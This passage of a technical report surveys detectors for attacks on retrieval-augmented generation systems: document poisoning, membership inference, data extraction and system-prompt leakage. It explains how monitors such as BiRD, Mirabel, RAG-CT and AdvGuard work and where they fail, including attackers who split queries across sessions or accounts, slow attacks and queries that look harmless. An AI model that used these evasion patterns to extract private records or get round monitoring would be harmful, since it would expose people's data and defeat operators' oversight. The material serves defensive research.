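Here M is the number of queries, n_A and n_B are the numbers of lists that contain A and B, and n_AB is the number that contain both. If A appears for 50 of 10,000 queries and B for 40, they would appear together 0.2 times on average by chance. If they appear together in 30 lists, their lift is 30 / 0.2 = 150.

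Many harmless pairs also have high lifts. Neighbouring chunks of a staff handbook contain some of the same text, so each might appear in 400 lists and share 350 of them, which gives a lift of 22. Rare documents can have much higher lifts. Two memos that each appear once, in the same list, have a lift of 10,000. The monitor should therefore require a minimum number of shared lists and ignore pairs from the same document. It can also prioritise pairs of documents that entered the store at about the same time but have no obvious connection, such as a shared project or author.

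Thornton's clustering detector used this kind of signal and had the lowest F1 of the four methods on the security forum, at 0.003. At that score, fewer than one in 500 flagged documents was planted, whatever the recall. Documents on the same technical subject naturally appear together, so co-retrieval is probably more useful for investigating a document already under suspicion than for finding one. A reviewer who has identified a false page on bank details can list the documents repeatedly retrieved with it and check those too.

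### Comparing rankings in both directions

The remaining two methods use the embeddings. *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary search, which ranks documents by their similarity to the question (the forward ranking). It then uses each retrieved document as a query and ranks the documents most similar to it (the backward ranking). Several planted documents aimed at one question usually lie close to it and to one another, so their backward rankings should resemble the forward one. Gao and colleagues found that the backward rankings of benign documents differ more, because those documents are more spread out.

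To compare the rankings, BiRD uses Spearman's correlation on the documents that appear in both:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of shared documents and dᵢ is the difference between a document's two ranks. The final score is

S = similarity to the question / (1 − ρ)

and BiRD removes documents that score above 2.5. Suppose four documents are in both lists and the backward ranking only swaps the last two. The sum of squared differences is 2, so ρ is 0.8. With a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and BiRD removes the document. If the backward order were unrelated to the forward one (ρ = 0), the score would be 0.8 and the document would stay.

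Like QPD, this score is unreliable when it is based on little data. If two lists share only two documents, in the same order, ρ is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

Gao and colleagues tested BiRD on three question collections with three retrievers and three language models, planting five documents per question. Attack success fell in all 27 combinations, by between 39 and 87 percentage points, with the largest drop from 93% to 6%. Both parts of the score contributed. In one test on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the attack success rate was 53% when the filter used only similarity to the question, 44% when it used only the comparison of rankings, and 16% when it used both.

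Without an attack, BiRD lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average and by 22 in the worst case, presumably because it removed useful documents. It also did little against prompt injection, in which planted text contains instructions for the model. The success rate of these attacks changed by no more than 7 points in either direction. BiRD added about 0.9 seconds per query on average, but a monitor could avoid the delay by running the comparison later on logged results, as long as it used the same version of the index.

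Gao and colleagues don't report what share of harmless documents BiRD removes. They also chose the threshold using planted documents from PoisonedRAG, the attack against which BiRD did best, so some of that success may come from tuning. They used the same threshold against prompt injection, where BiRD performed about the same as no defence.

Legitimate documents can also form tight groups around a question. A leave policy, its summary and an FAQ may all lie close to a question about parental leave and have nearly the same neighbours. Li and colleagues tested a related detector, CoordGuard, which looks for groups of results that are similar both to one another and to the question. Across seven embedding models, its AUC for telling poisoned queries from harmless ones was only 0.66 to 0.74.

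When CoordGuard removed the most suspicious group every time it found one, attack success fell from 57.6% to 16.7%, but accuracy on clean data also fell, from 32.8% to 19.2%. A version that acted only on unusually high scores kept accuracy at 31.5%, but 33.1% of attacks succeeded. If a monitor only raises alerts, wrongly flagging a group takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't damage the answer.

### Distance from normal documents

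Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, compare a suspicious document with a set of clean ones. The operator first chooses the queries to protect and collects trusted documents for them, called the anchor set. The test then measures how far a new document's embedding x lies from the anchors' average μ, allowing for the directions in which the anchors normally vary:

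s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the anchors vary in each direction. For example, two-dimensional anchors might have a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same ordinary distance from the centre. But the first scores 4/4 = 1, which is unremarkable, and the second scores 4/0.25 = 16, because the anchors rarely lie that far from the centre vertically.

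Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the anchor set may contain too few documents to estimate the variation in all of them. The matrix is then unstable or impossible to invert. Xian and colleagues correct this by mixing in a simpler matrix that assumes the same variance in every direction:

Σ_β = (1 − β)S + β (tr(S)/d) I

Here S is the covariance measured from the anchors, tr(S)/d is the average variance over the d dimensions, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the correction. With β = 0.1, the two points above score about 1.0 and 9.1. With β = 1, they would both score 1.9, so the test could not separate them. In the experiments, detection stayed at 99% for β up to 0.01 and fell to 95–98% at 0.2.

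The main tests covered 225 combinations of medical documents, retrievers, questions and planted information. The method detected over 98% of planted documents with two of the retrievers and over 95% with the third, Contriever. A simpler check on the length of the embedding vector detected fewer than half of them, except with Contriever, where it did about as well as the method.

Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the anchors' own scores, so about 5% of clean documents that resemble the anchors will be flagged by mistake. Clean documents on a new subject or in an unfamiliar style may exceed the threshold far more often. The operator also needs a clean anchor set for each group of protected queries, which is realistic for payments or drug doses but not for every question that staff might ask. Much of the planted information, such as a person's contact details, was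 unrelated to the medical questions, which may have made the documents easier to detect than ones containing plausible false answers.

A threshold set on clean examples may not keep its intended error rate on other documents. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a related detector called DRS, which also looks for unusual shifts in directions where clean embeddings vary little. They set it to flag 1% of clean documents, but it flagged 10.3%. Of the 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences they surveyed, 12 reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used.

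Kumar and Sahaym also found that many high detection scores depend on an artificial trait in the test documents. When they removed it from one set of planted passages, a published filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%, even though 93% of the passages still reached the results. Xian and colleagues used documents with the same trait in their main tests, so their 98% detection rate may not hold for planted documents without it.

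## Single queries that match one record too closely

Similarity scores can reveal a suspicious query, such as one meant for membership inference or for extracting a particular record. An ordinary question about parental leave matches several chunks about equally, with scores of perhaps 0.52 for the handbook, 0.51 for an FAQ and 0.50 for an old memo. A query that closely describes one patient's letter might score 0.90 for that letter and below 0.50 for everything else.

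Two detectors, Mirabel and RAG-CT, look for this spike. They use only the scores, so they can flag a query even if its wording isn't suspicious. Mirabel compares the top score with the scores of all records in the store, while RAG-CT compares it with those of the next few results.

### Mirabel's threshold

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, designed Mirabel to detect membership inference. Some chunk always comes first, and in a large store its score will be fairly high by chance. If 10,000 scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest will usually be about 0.49. Mirabel therefore estimates how high the top score could plausibly be if it were only the largest of many ordinary scores:

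1. Compare the query with all n chunks and set the highest score aside.
2. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the remaining scores.
3. Calculate the threshold τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ/√(2 ln n), where c = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ)).
4. Flag the query if the highest score exceeds τ.

The threshold comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many independent draws from a normal distribution. The first two terms of τ approximate the centre of the Gumbel distribution, and the third adds a safety margin. The significance level ρ is the share of ordinary queries expected to exceed the threshold by chance. Choi and colleagues set ρ to 0.05, which gives c = 2.97.

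For the store above, √(2 ln 10,000) is 4.29. The centre is 0.30 + 0.05 × 4.29 = 0.515, and the margin is 2.97 × 0.05 / 4.29 = 0.035, so the threshold is about 0.55. Mirabel would flag the query about the patient's letter, which scores 0.90, but not the question about parental leave, which scores 0.52. The threshold rises slowly with the size of the store. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would be 0.53 for 1,000 chunks and 0.59 for a million.

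This formula leaves out two smaller terms of the Gumbel centre. At this size, including them would lower the threshold to about 0.52. If the scores were normal and independent, a threshold of 0.55 would flag only about 0.3% of ordinary queries instead of the intended 5%. An independent re-test, *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026), found that Mirabel flagged 52–88% of honest queries, so chance can't explain most of its false alarms.

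A log of the top-k results isn't enough to run Mirabel later, because the threshold depends on the scores of chunks that the search didn't return. The operator would also have to record n, μ and σ for each query. An approximate search such as HNSW never calculates most of the scores, but comparing the query with a random sample of 1,000 chunks would be enough to estimate μ and σ. In the example, the resulting threshold would usually be within about 0.01 of the true one. The scores should come from the embedding search, since a reranker's scores can have a completely different distribution.

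### When the scores are not normal

Mirabel assumes that all scores except the highest follow a normal distribution. Choi and colleagues checked this with a standard test in which a low p-value is evidence against normality. The average p-value was 0.47 for ordinary queries and between 0.001 and 0.027 for three kinds of membership inference query. Removing the highest score raised the averages for membership inference queries to between 0.23 and 0.51. This is consistent with one unusually high score among otherwise ordinary ones. However, a high p-value only means that the test found no clear evidence against normality, and an average can hide many individual queries for which the assumption fails.

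The assumption is likely to fail when a store has many documents on the subject of the question. Suppose 9,800 chunks score 0.30 on average, as before, and another 200 about parental leave score 0.60 on average. Each group has the same standard deviation of 0.05. The overall standard deviation rises to 0.065 and the threshold to 0.63. But the best of the 200 leave chunks will usually score about 0.74, so Mirabel flags a question about parental leave even though dozens of chunks match it almost equally well.

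*Five Queries Are Enough* gives a related explanation for Mirabel's false alarms. In the paper's test collections, people ask about subjects that the documents cover in detail, as they would with a company's own document store. Mirabel's designers had measured its effect on honest users with general-knowledge questions, which are less closely tied to particular documents.

Scores also aren't independent when chunks overlap or a document has copies. This has little effect on Mirabel's detection. If the store contains the patient's letter twice, the second copy barely changes the mean and standard deviation of 10,000 scores, so Mirabel still flags the query. It does affect Choi and colleagues' defence, which removes the top document from a flagged query's results and answers from the rest. If only one copy is removed, the model can still answer from the other.

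How much a probe's target stands out from the other documents also depends on the embedding model. If the model gives high similarity to any two texts that share a prominent word, such as "COVID", the target will stand out less in a store about COVID-19.

### How many probes Mirabel found

Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel on three collections of medical and scientific texts, using three published membership inference attacks. Two of the attacks, S²MIA and MBA, use queries that contain long passages of the target document. The third, IA, uses queries that look like natural questions about it. For comparison, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o classify each query as natural or probing without access to the document store.

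The table shows the recall of both detectors, along with Mirabel's recall in the re-test by *Five Queries Are Enough*:

| Attack | Collection | Mirabel | GPT-4o filter | Mirabel, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | NFCorpus | 100% | 96.2% | 82.4% |
| S²MIA | SCIDOCS | 99.2% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| S²MIA | TREC-COVID | 93.0% | 97.0% | 54.1% |
| MBA | NFCorpus | 100% | 98.6% | 44.8% |
| MBA | SCIDOCS | 100% | 98.6% | 59.3% |
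| MBA | TREC-COVID | 99.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% |
| IA | NFCorpus | 89.6% | 0.6% | 72.5% |
| IA | SCIDOCS | 92.8% | 1.6% | 99.3% |
| IA | TREC-COVID | 67.0% | 0% | 40.0% |

(Choi and colleagues' paper appears to print Mirabel's IA results under the wrong headings. The recall figures above are the ones that agree with its F1 scores.)

In the first test, the GPT-4o filter missed almost every IA query because their wording looks natural, while Mirabel found 67–93% of them. The re-test used a similar filter based on GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller OpenAI model, which found between 7% and 44% of IA queries. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better, but any filter that reads only the query lacks the most useful evidence, which is how closely the query matches a private record.

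For the two attacks that copy long passages, the filter may be the better choice. Choi and colleagues' main comparison counts probes for absent documents as harmless, so the filter scores lower when it flags them. When they compared only honest queries with probes for documents in the store, the filter classified 94–100% of queries correctly for these two attacks, and Mirabel 87–98%. For IA, Mirabel classified 81–82% correctly and the filter at most 50%. An operator could reasonably run both, since the filter can also catch an obvious probe for a record that isn't in the store.

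Mirabel's recall may have been lower in the re-test because the re-test used a different embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2 instead of BGE-M3. The re-test's sample of 1,000 queries per attack may also have included probes for absent documents, which usually produce no spike. Recall of 90% or more may not carry over to another store, so operators should test the detector on their own documents and embedding model.

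A missed query does not necessarily give the attacker an answer. On TREC-COVID, Mirabel missed a third of the IA queries, yet removing the top document for the others cut the attack's accuracy from 75% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the missed queries were often too general to reveal much about one document. Averaged over the three collections, the defence reduced accuracy as follows:

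| Attack | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | 64% | 52% |
| MBA | 87% | 59% |
| IA | 85% | 53% |

### RAG-CT and the gap between first and second

*RAG-CT* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) applies a similar idea to the extraction of personal information, such as phone numbers and dates of birth. It needs only the top-k scores, so an operator can run it on an existing log. In the main tests, k was 3.

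It first turns the scores s₁, …, sₖ into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and then measures how evenly spread they are:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Ĥ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

Ĥ is normalised entropy, which Cisco's scanner also uses to measure spread. Here it falls from 1 towards 0 as the first result pulls ahead of the others. RAG-CT then subtracts the second score from the first and rescales this gap to a value M̂ between 0 and 1. The final score combines the two measures:

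A = α(1 − Ĥ) + βM̂

The weights α and β determine how much each measure counts. RAG-CT flags a query when A reaches a threshold, by default 0.5.

Entropy contributes very little if the inputs are ordinary cosine similarities. For scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.40, the softmax shares are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27, which are still fairly even. The next table compares this spike with an ordinary result list, before and after multiplying the scores by 10:

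| Top three scores | Entropy | Entropy after multiplying by 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.90, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Without rescaling, even this extreme spike lowers entropy by only 0.03, so the combined score depends mostly on the gap. Three scores between 0 and 1 cannot have an entropy below 0.89. Lyu and colleagues report that malicious queries had lower entropy and that the combined score worked better than either measure alone. Their scores may therefore have been on a larger scale, since the formula uses dot products, which can exceed 1 if the embeddings don't have a length of 1.

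Retrieving more results weakens the entropy measure further. If the first result scores 0.90 and the other nine each score 0.40, entropy rises to 0.99. Lyu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as k increased, but a longer result list also gives the model more private text to leak.

The gap also has to be on a common scale, so RAG-CT uses min–max normalisation, which sets the smallest gap to 0 and the largest to 1. If gaps range from 0 to 0.5, a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.4. If a later query with a gap of 0.8 widened the range, a gap of 0.2 would become 0.25, so the range should stay fixed between updates. Lyu and colleagues don't give the range they used, or the values of α and β, so anyone who rebuilds the detector has to choose them.

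Overlapping chunks are a bigger problem for RAG-CT than for Mirabel. A query about a sentence that appears in two neighbouring chunks may score 0.90 against one and 0.88 against the other, a gap of only 0.02. Measuring the gap between the best chunks of the two highest-ranked documents would avoid this, unless the store has two copies of the same file.

### How much leakage RAG-CT prevented

Lyu and colleagues tested RAG-CT on conversations between doctors and patients, using 100 prompts from each of four extraction attacks. These are the results with a Llama 2 model:

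| Attack | Queries that leaked personal data | Items of personal data leaked | Chunks leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 75% → 0% | 78 → 0 | 105 → 2 |
| PIDE | 69% → 0% | 73 → 0 | 124 → 6 |
| RAG-Thief | 72% → 3% | 81 → 3 | 156 → 22 |
| Pirate | 93% → 8% | 97 → 11 | 212 → 67 |

RAG-CT also kept the share of leaking queries at or below 6% with the two other language models in this test. It did better overall than the four other defences in the comparison. For example, with a rule-based filter, 3% of TGTB queries leaked personal data, but 29% of Pirate queries still did. The number of leaked chunks fell less sharply than the number of leaked personal details, and Pirate queries still leaked about a third of the chunks.

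Lyu and colleagues don't report how many ordinary queries RAG-CT flags. A detector that blocked every query would reduce all the figures in the table to zero, so the figures show that RAG-CT stops these attacks but not whether it lets honest users' queries through. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 studies of RAG protection and found that most of them used attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. Mirabel and RAG-CT could both perform worse against an attacker who knows how they work.

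Some extraction attacks produce the opposite pattern. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* notes that many of them vary their queries as widely as possible to reach more of the store. The resulting queries are often unnatural and match even their top results poorly. A common defence is to withhold results below a minimum similarity, which also removes moderately relevant documents from legitimate searches. A monitor can record unusually low top scores as well as high ones, but a question that the store can't answer will also produce a low score.

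### Honest lookups that look like probes

A spike in the scores shows that a query has a specific match in the store, which is usually what a search engine should find. *Surprise* (Bahri, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used extreme-value statistics much like Mirabel's to decide which search results to show. The method models the scores of irrelevant documents and treats a result as relevant if its score is surprisingly high compared with them.

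One of Bahri and colleagues' tests closely resembles membership inference, although its purpose was to improve search. They split news articles in two, used the first parts as queries, and indexed the second parts of only half the articles. The system had to return the matching part if it was in the index and nothing if it wasn't. Their method was right 61% of the time, more often than any alternative they tested.

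The gap that RAG-CT treats as suspicious is also common in successful searches. In *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) found that factual questions typically produce a large gap between a few relevant documents and the rest. They use the largest gap to decide how many documents to give the model. If two documents answer the question, the gap comes after the second and RAG-CT should not flag it. If only one does, the pattern is the same as in an attack. Questions that need information from many documents had more irregular gaps, so a detector tested mainly on such questions would appear to raise few false alarms.

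Several everyday queries should produce a spike:

| Honest query | Why one record stands out | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The exact title of a report | The title appears in only one document | Is the report open to all staff? |
| An order number | Only one order has that number | Does the order belong to this customer? |
| A sentence quoted from a letter | The letter contains the same words | Did this user write or receive the letter? |
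| A patient's question about their own file | The question includes the patient's name and treatment | Does the account belong to the patient? |

Order numbers may not produce a spike in an embedding search, because embeddings represent meaning and two order numbers mean nearly the same thing. A keyword search will usually find the exact number and score that record far above any other. If a system combines both searches, the log should record the two scores separately so that a reviewer can see which one caused the alert.

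The patient's question is the hardest case, because a stranger who knows the patient's name and treatment could send the same words. Both queries would get the same scores and the same result from any filter that checks only the query. A reviewer can distinguish them only by knowing who sent the query and whether that person may read the file. Mirabel's automatic response could also do harm, since it would hide the patient's own file from the patient.

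Access filters remove much of this uncertainty. If the system searches only files the user is allowed to open, a stranger's query can't match the patient's file, and the patient's own query reveals nothing the patient isn't allowed to know. Spikes matter most when people can ask questions about records they can't open directly, as when a customer-service chatbot draws on past complaints.

An operator can therefore combine the spike with other fields in the log. Suppose a clinic's system receives 100,000 queries a month and 5,000 of them produce a spike. Of those, 4,000 match public leaflets or forms and 1,000 match personal records. Comparing the accounts behind those 1,000 queries with the appointment system might show that all but 20 came from the patient or from staff treating them. A reviewer can read the remaining 20, although some will probably be from a doctor covering for a colleague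 whose name is still on the appointment.

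## Changes in the query stream and patterns across a session

Mirabel and RAG-CT examine each query by itself, so they can miss an extraction attack in which every query looks ordinary. Detecting such an attack requires comparing many queries. A monitor can check whether users as a whole are asking about different subjects than before, or track what a single account retrieves over several weeks.

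### Comparing this week with a reference period

The simplest comparison sorts queries into clusters by meaning and tracks each cluster's share of the traffic. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether loan applicants have changed since they built a credit model, combines these changes into one number:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is cluster i's share of queries in the reference period and aᵢ is its share now. In this invented example, a company has sorted its staff's questions into four clusters:

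| Cluster | Last month | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT support | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| Leave | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Expenses | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Pensions | 5% | 20% | 0.208 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.235 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This week's PSI of 0.235 is close to the upper threshold, and pensions account for almost 90% of it.

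The rule of thumb doesn't account for sample size. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI will average about (c − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where c is the number of clusters and n and m are the numbers of queries in the two periods. This average is about 0.4 with 100 clusters and 500 queries in each period, but less than 0.01 with 20 clusters and 5,000 queries in each. The operator also needs an extra category for queries far from every cluster centre. Otherwise, queries on a new subject will be counted in the nearest existing cluster.

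Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the embeddings directly, without clusters:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The function k measures the similarity of two queries, x and x′ are queries from the reference period, and y and y′ are from this week. If the average similarity is 0.42 within the reference period, 0.46 within this week and 0.40 between the two, MMD² is 0.42 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.08. To test whether 0.08 is unusual, the operator can shuffle the queries between the two periods 1,000 times and recalculate MMD² each time. If only three shuffles give 0.08 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling whole accounts is better, because one person's queries tend to resemble each other.

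If k is the dot product, MMD² is the squared distance between the two average embeddings, so it does not detect queries spreading out evenly in all directions. A Gaussian k, which falls towards zero as two queries move apart, can detect this change.

A third method is to train a classifier to tell the two periods apart and test it on queries it hasn't seen. If the periods are equally represented and nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test queries, chance rarely moves the result by more than three percentage points, so 56% would indicate a real change. With 100,000 test queries, even 50.5% is statistically clear, though the change is probably too small to matter. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a study of extraction attacks, used a similar test to check that samples of 1,000 documents had the same mix of content as the full collections. The main advantage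 for monitoring is that the classifier ranks individual queries, so a reviewer can read the ones most typical of the new week.

These tests are poor at detecting extraction attacks. If an attacker adds 1,000 queries, spread evenly over the four clusters above, to a normal week of 25,000, the PSI is about 0.001, which is too small to notice. Tests of the whole stream are more useful for checking whether the baselines of other detectors are out of date.

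### Innocent causes of a change

When a test does find a change, the cause is usually harmless, and the log can help to identify it:

| Cause | What the log shows | Field to check |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch | Many accounts ask about one new subject and retrieve new documents | Source identifiers, joined to the record of document changes |
| News event | Questions on one subject rise within hours and later fade | Time and original question |
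| New user group | The change disappears when the operator leaves out new accounts | Account |
| New embedding model | Every cluster moves at the same moment | Embedding model version |
| Software agents | A few accounts send long, rapid series of searches, often at night | Account, session and time |

The operator can test an explanation by removing the supposed cause and repeating the calculation. If 300 new employees joined this week and the PSI falls from 0.235 to 0.02 without their queries, they explain most of the change. This doesn't prove that all 300 accounts are harmless, since an attacker's account may also be new.

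When the embedding model changes, new embeddings can't be compared with old ones, even if people ask the same questions. The operator has to embed the old questions again with the new model. If the text of those questions has been deleted for privacy reasons, the reference period has to restart on the day of the switch.

Software agents cause the most confusion. An AI agent researching a report for one employee may send more searches in an hour than she would in a month. If it uses her account, she will appear to be reading the whole store. Giving each agent its own account avoids this.

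### How much of the store one account has seen

The benchmark of extraction attacks introduced earlier, *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measures how efficiently a series of queries explores a store. When the attacker wants everything in the store, its measure is

distinct ratio = number of different chunks retrieved / number of slots returned

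The ratio is low for someone who asks similar questions every day, because they keep getting the same chunks, whereas someone copying the store tries to avoid repeats. The examples below use a store of N = 10,000 chunks and k = 5 results per query. The figures for the copying account assume that each query retrieves chunks at random, which gives an average of N(1 − (1 − k/N)ᵀ) different chunks after T queries.

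| Account | Queries | Slots | Different chunks | Distinct ratio | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 400 | 2,000 | 120 | 6% | 1.2% |
| New employee, first week | 20 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0.75% |
| Account copying the store, early | 200 | 1,000 | 952 | 95% | 9.5% |
| The same account, later | 10,000 | 50,000 | 9,933 | 20% | 99% |

The ratio is misleading for both accounts. It is high for the new employee because she has asked few questions, and it falls for the copying account as fewer unseen chunks remain. The monitor should therefore also track how much of the store each account has retrieved, and compare accounts that have sent similar numbers of queries.

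The ratio of different documents to result slots can be low even during a successful attack. *Connect the Dots* allowed three attacks 1,000 queries each, with ten results per query, on stores of 1,000 documents. On average, the attacks reached 66.8%, 46.1% and 9.6% of the documents. The most successful one therefore retrieved about 668 different documents in up to 10,000 slots, a ratio of roughly 7%. That is close to the payroll clerk's ratio, but the share of the store it retrieved would have revealed the attack.

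The number of new chunks per 100 queries is another useful measure. An employee with a settled job should retrieve fewer new chunks over time. The most successful attack in *Connect the Dots* kept retrieving new documents throughout, but the other two slowed down earlier, so a falling number doesn't prove that an account is harmless. An auditor may also keep retrieving new documents for months, so it is best to compare auditors with each other.

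### What extraction attacks look like in the log

The benchmark tested six attacks on four collections, including medical conversations and company email. The table gives their average distinct ratios, with and without a rule that withholds results below a minimum similarity:

| Attack | Pattern in the log | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TT | Readable sentences on random subjects, often retrieving the same chunks | 11.7% | 6.0% |
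| R-TK | Meaningless strings of words, with many repeated chunks | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions about related subjects | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| CopyBreak | Jumps to new subjects, then runs of text next to chunks already retrieved | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| R-EB | Unnatural queries that match poorly but reach widely | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Unnatural queries, each retrieving material far from earlier results | 60.9% | 24.0% |

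No single ratio separates all six from honest users. A limit of 50% would catch only R-EB and DGEA, and it would also flag many new employees.

The attacks that reach furthest also tend to have low similarity scores. On the medical conversations, most scores were around 0.2 for R-EB and DGEA and around 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak. A minimum similarity of 0.3 therefore sharply reduced the ratios for R-EB and DGEA but had less effect on those for IKEA and CopyBreak. A minimum of 0.5 or 0.7 brought the ratio close to zero for nearly every attack, but legitimate searches then found far fewer of the relevant documents. These thresholds can't be copied to another system because typical scores differ between embedding models.

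The rule can even raise the distinct ratio, as it did for IKEA, presumably because it removed more repeated chunks than new ones. An operator who introduces such a rule should calculate new baselines for every account.

Filters that read only the query don't solve the problem either. In the benchmark, a language model could block most queries from the five attacks that openly ask for the retrieved text to be repeated, but not IKEA's. Similarly, when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in *Connect the Dots*, an attack with obvious instructions recovered nothing, while the most successful one, whose questions looked harmless, reached 47–80% of the documents.

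### Linking similar queries in a graph

Besides counting chunks, a monitor can look at how an account's queries relate to each other. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, describe a detector of this kind called AdvGuard. It protects a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, which attackers often try to recover by asking for it in many different ways. AdvGuard works on one session at a time:

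1. A classifier reads each new query and blocks it if it is an obvious attempt to extract the instructions.
2. AdvGuard embeds each remaining query and links it to the most similar earlier query, provided that their similarity exceeds a threshold set on 10,000 harmless queries.
3. It adds up the similarities of the links in each connected group. Three links of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of 2.4.
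4. Once a group contains 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high.
5. A neural network then examines the shape of the group and decides whether to block the session.

The last step is necessary because honest users also rephrase their questions. Someone who edits a letter over 40 messages produces a large group with a high score. To distinguish such users from dishonest ones, the network can use differences in the group's shape, for example between a chain, where each query resembles the one before, and a star, where many queries resemble a single one.

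Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on four kinds of attack mixed with five sets of harmless queries. It found 91–100% of the malicious queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. For one of the attacks, LeakAgent, two existing filters that read each query separately found about 35% and 71% of the malicious queries, while AdvGuard found at least 94%. In tests with real multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard found every attack query and wrongly flagged 1.3–3.4% of the harmless ones.

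One in ten queries in these tests was malicious, far more than an operator should expect. Nayan and colleagues mixed all four attacks with WildChat, a varied collection of real chatbot conversations, and reported a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 3.4%. Even with so many malicious queries, those rates imply that about a quarter of the flagged queries were harmless.

Nayan and colleagues did not test AdvGuard on document stores, where its central assumption, that an attacker's queries resemble each other, may not hold. Attempts to recover one system prompt are similar because they have the same target, but someone copying a whole store needs queries that differ, so AdvGuard may not link many of them. It is more likely to help against repeated questions about one record or topic, which the share of the store can't reveal. The researchers suggest that the method could extend to data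 theft, but the only other attacks they tested were jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules) and prompt injection. The false-positive rate for jailbreaks was 10.1%.

Waiting for 30 related queries is also riskier in a RAG system, because with ten results per query, an attacker could receive up to 300 chunks before the graph check starts. Starting earlier isn't a good alternative, because in one test, lowering the minimum from 30 queries to 10 reduced recall from 98% to 62%. AdvGuard also clears its graph regularly, for example every 24 hours, so a slow attacker's queries may never form a large enough group.

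### Several accounts working together

Like any other measure that tracks each account separately, AdvGuard doesn't cover attackers who divide their queries among several accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes the same weakness in earlier detectors that protected classifiers from long series of test queries. It also describes an alternative, Blacklight, which compares each query with a database of past queries from all users, although some attacks can get past Blacklight too.

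One person can avoid a session-based detector by opening new sessions. *Magnet* (2026) divided harmful tasks into smaller requests and sent each one to a fresh AI agent. This succeeded in 37.4% of runs on average, and the agents refused less often than when they received the same requests in a single conversation. *Magnet* therefore argues for monitoring the person or organisation behind the sessions.

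Attackers can spread their queries across thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. The companies were copying the model's abilities, not a document store, but the same approach could hide an extraction attack. Anthropic connected the accounts through information such as network addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, most of which a retrieval log doesn't contain.

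An operator with a reason to group some accounts can pool their results. Suppose 20 accounts have each retrieved 300 chunks from a store of 10,000. If they belong to one department, they might have retrieved only 900 different chunks in total, because colleagues need many of the same documents. If they had chosen chunks independently at random, the total would be about 4,560. A total of 5,500 would mean less overlap than chance would produce, which suggests that someone divided the work among them. Teams with separate responsibilities could also have little overlap, so the operator should compare the group with other teams.

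### Tests on RAG systems

There seems to be no published test of a detector that follows a user's session to find someone copying a document store. The closest work is *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (Singh, Pahuja and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor for RAG systems in which an AI agent plans its own searches and uses tools. A separate language model checks the query, the choice of tool, the retrieved documents, the tool's output and the final answer. After each check it updates a short written summary of anything suspicious, so it can combine weak signs from different stages.

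Singh and colleagues tested the system on 43,774 attacks and found that it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 6.5 on average. For poisoned text, the rate fell from 76.5% to 15.7%. Without the summary, attacks succeeded 26.4 percentage points more often. However, the summary covers only the steps taken to answer one query, and none of the test sets involved copying the store. The result supports the general idea of combining evidence over time but doesn't show how well it would work over a month of queries from one account.

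### Markers in retrieved text

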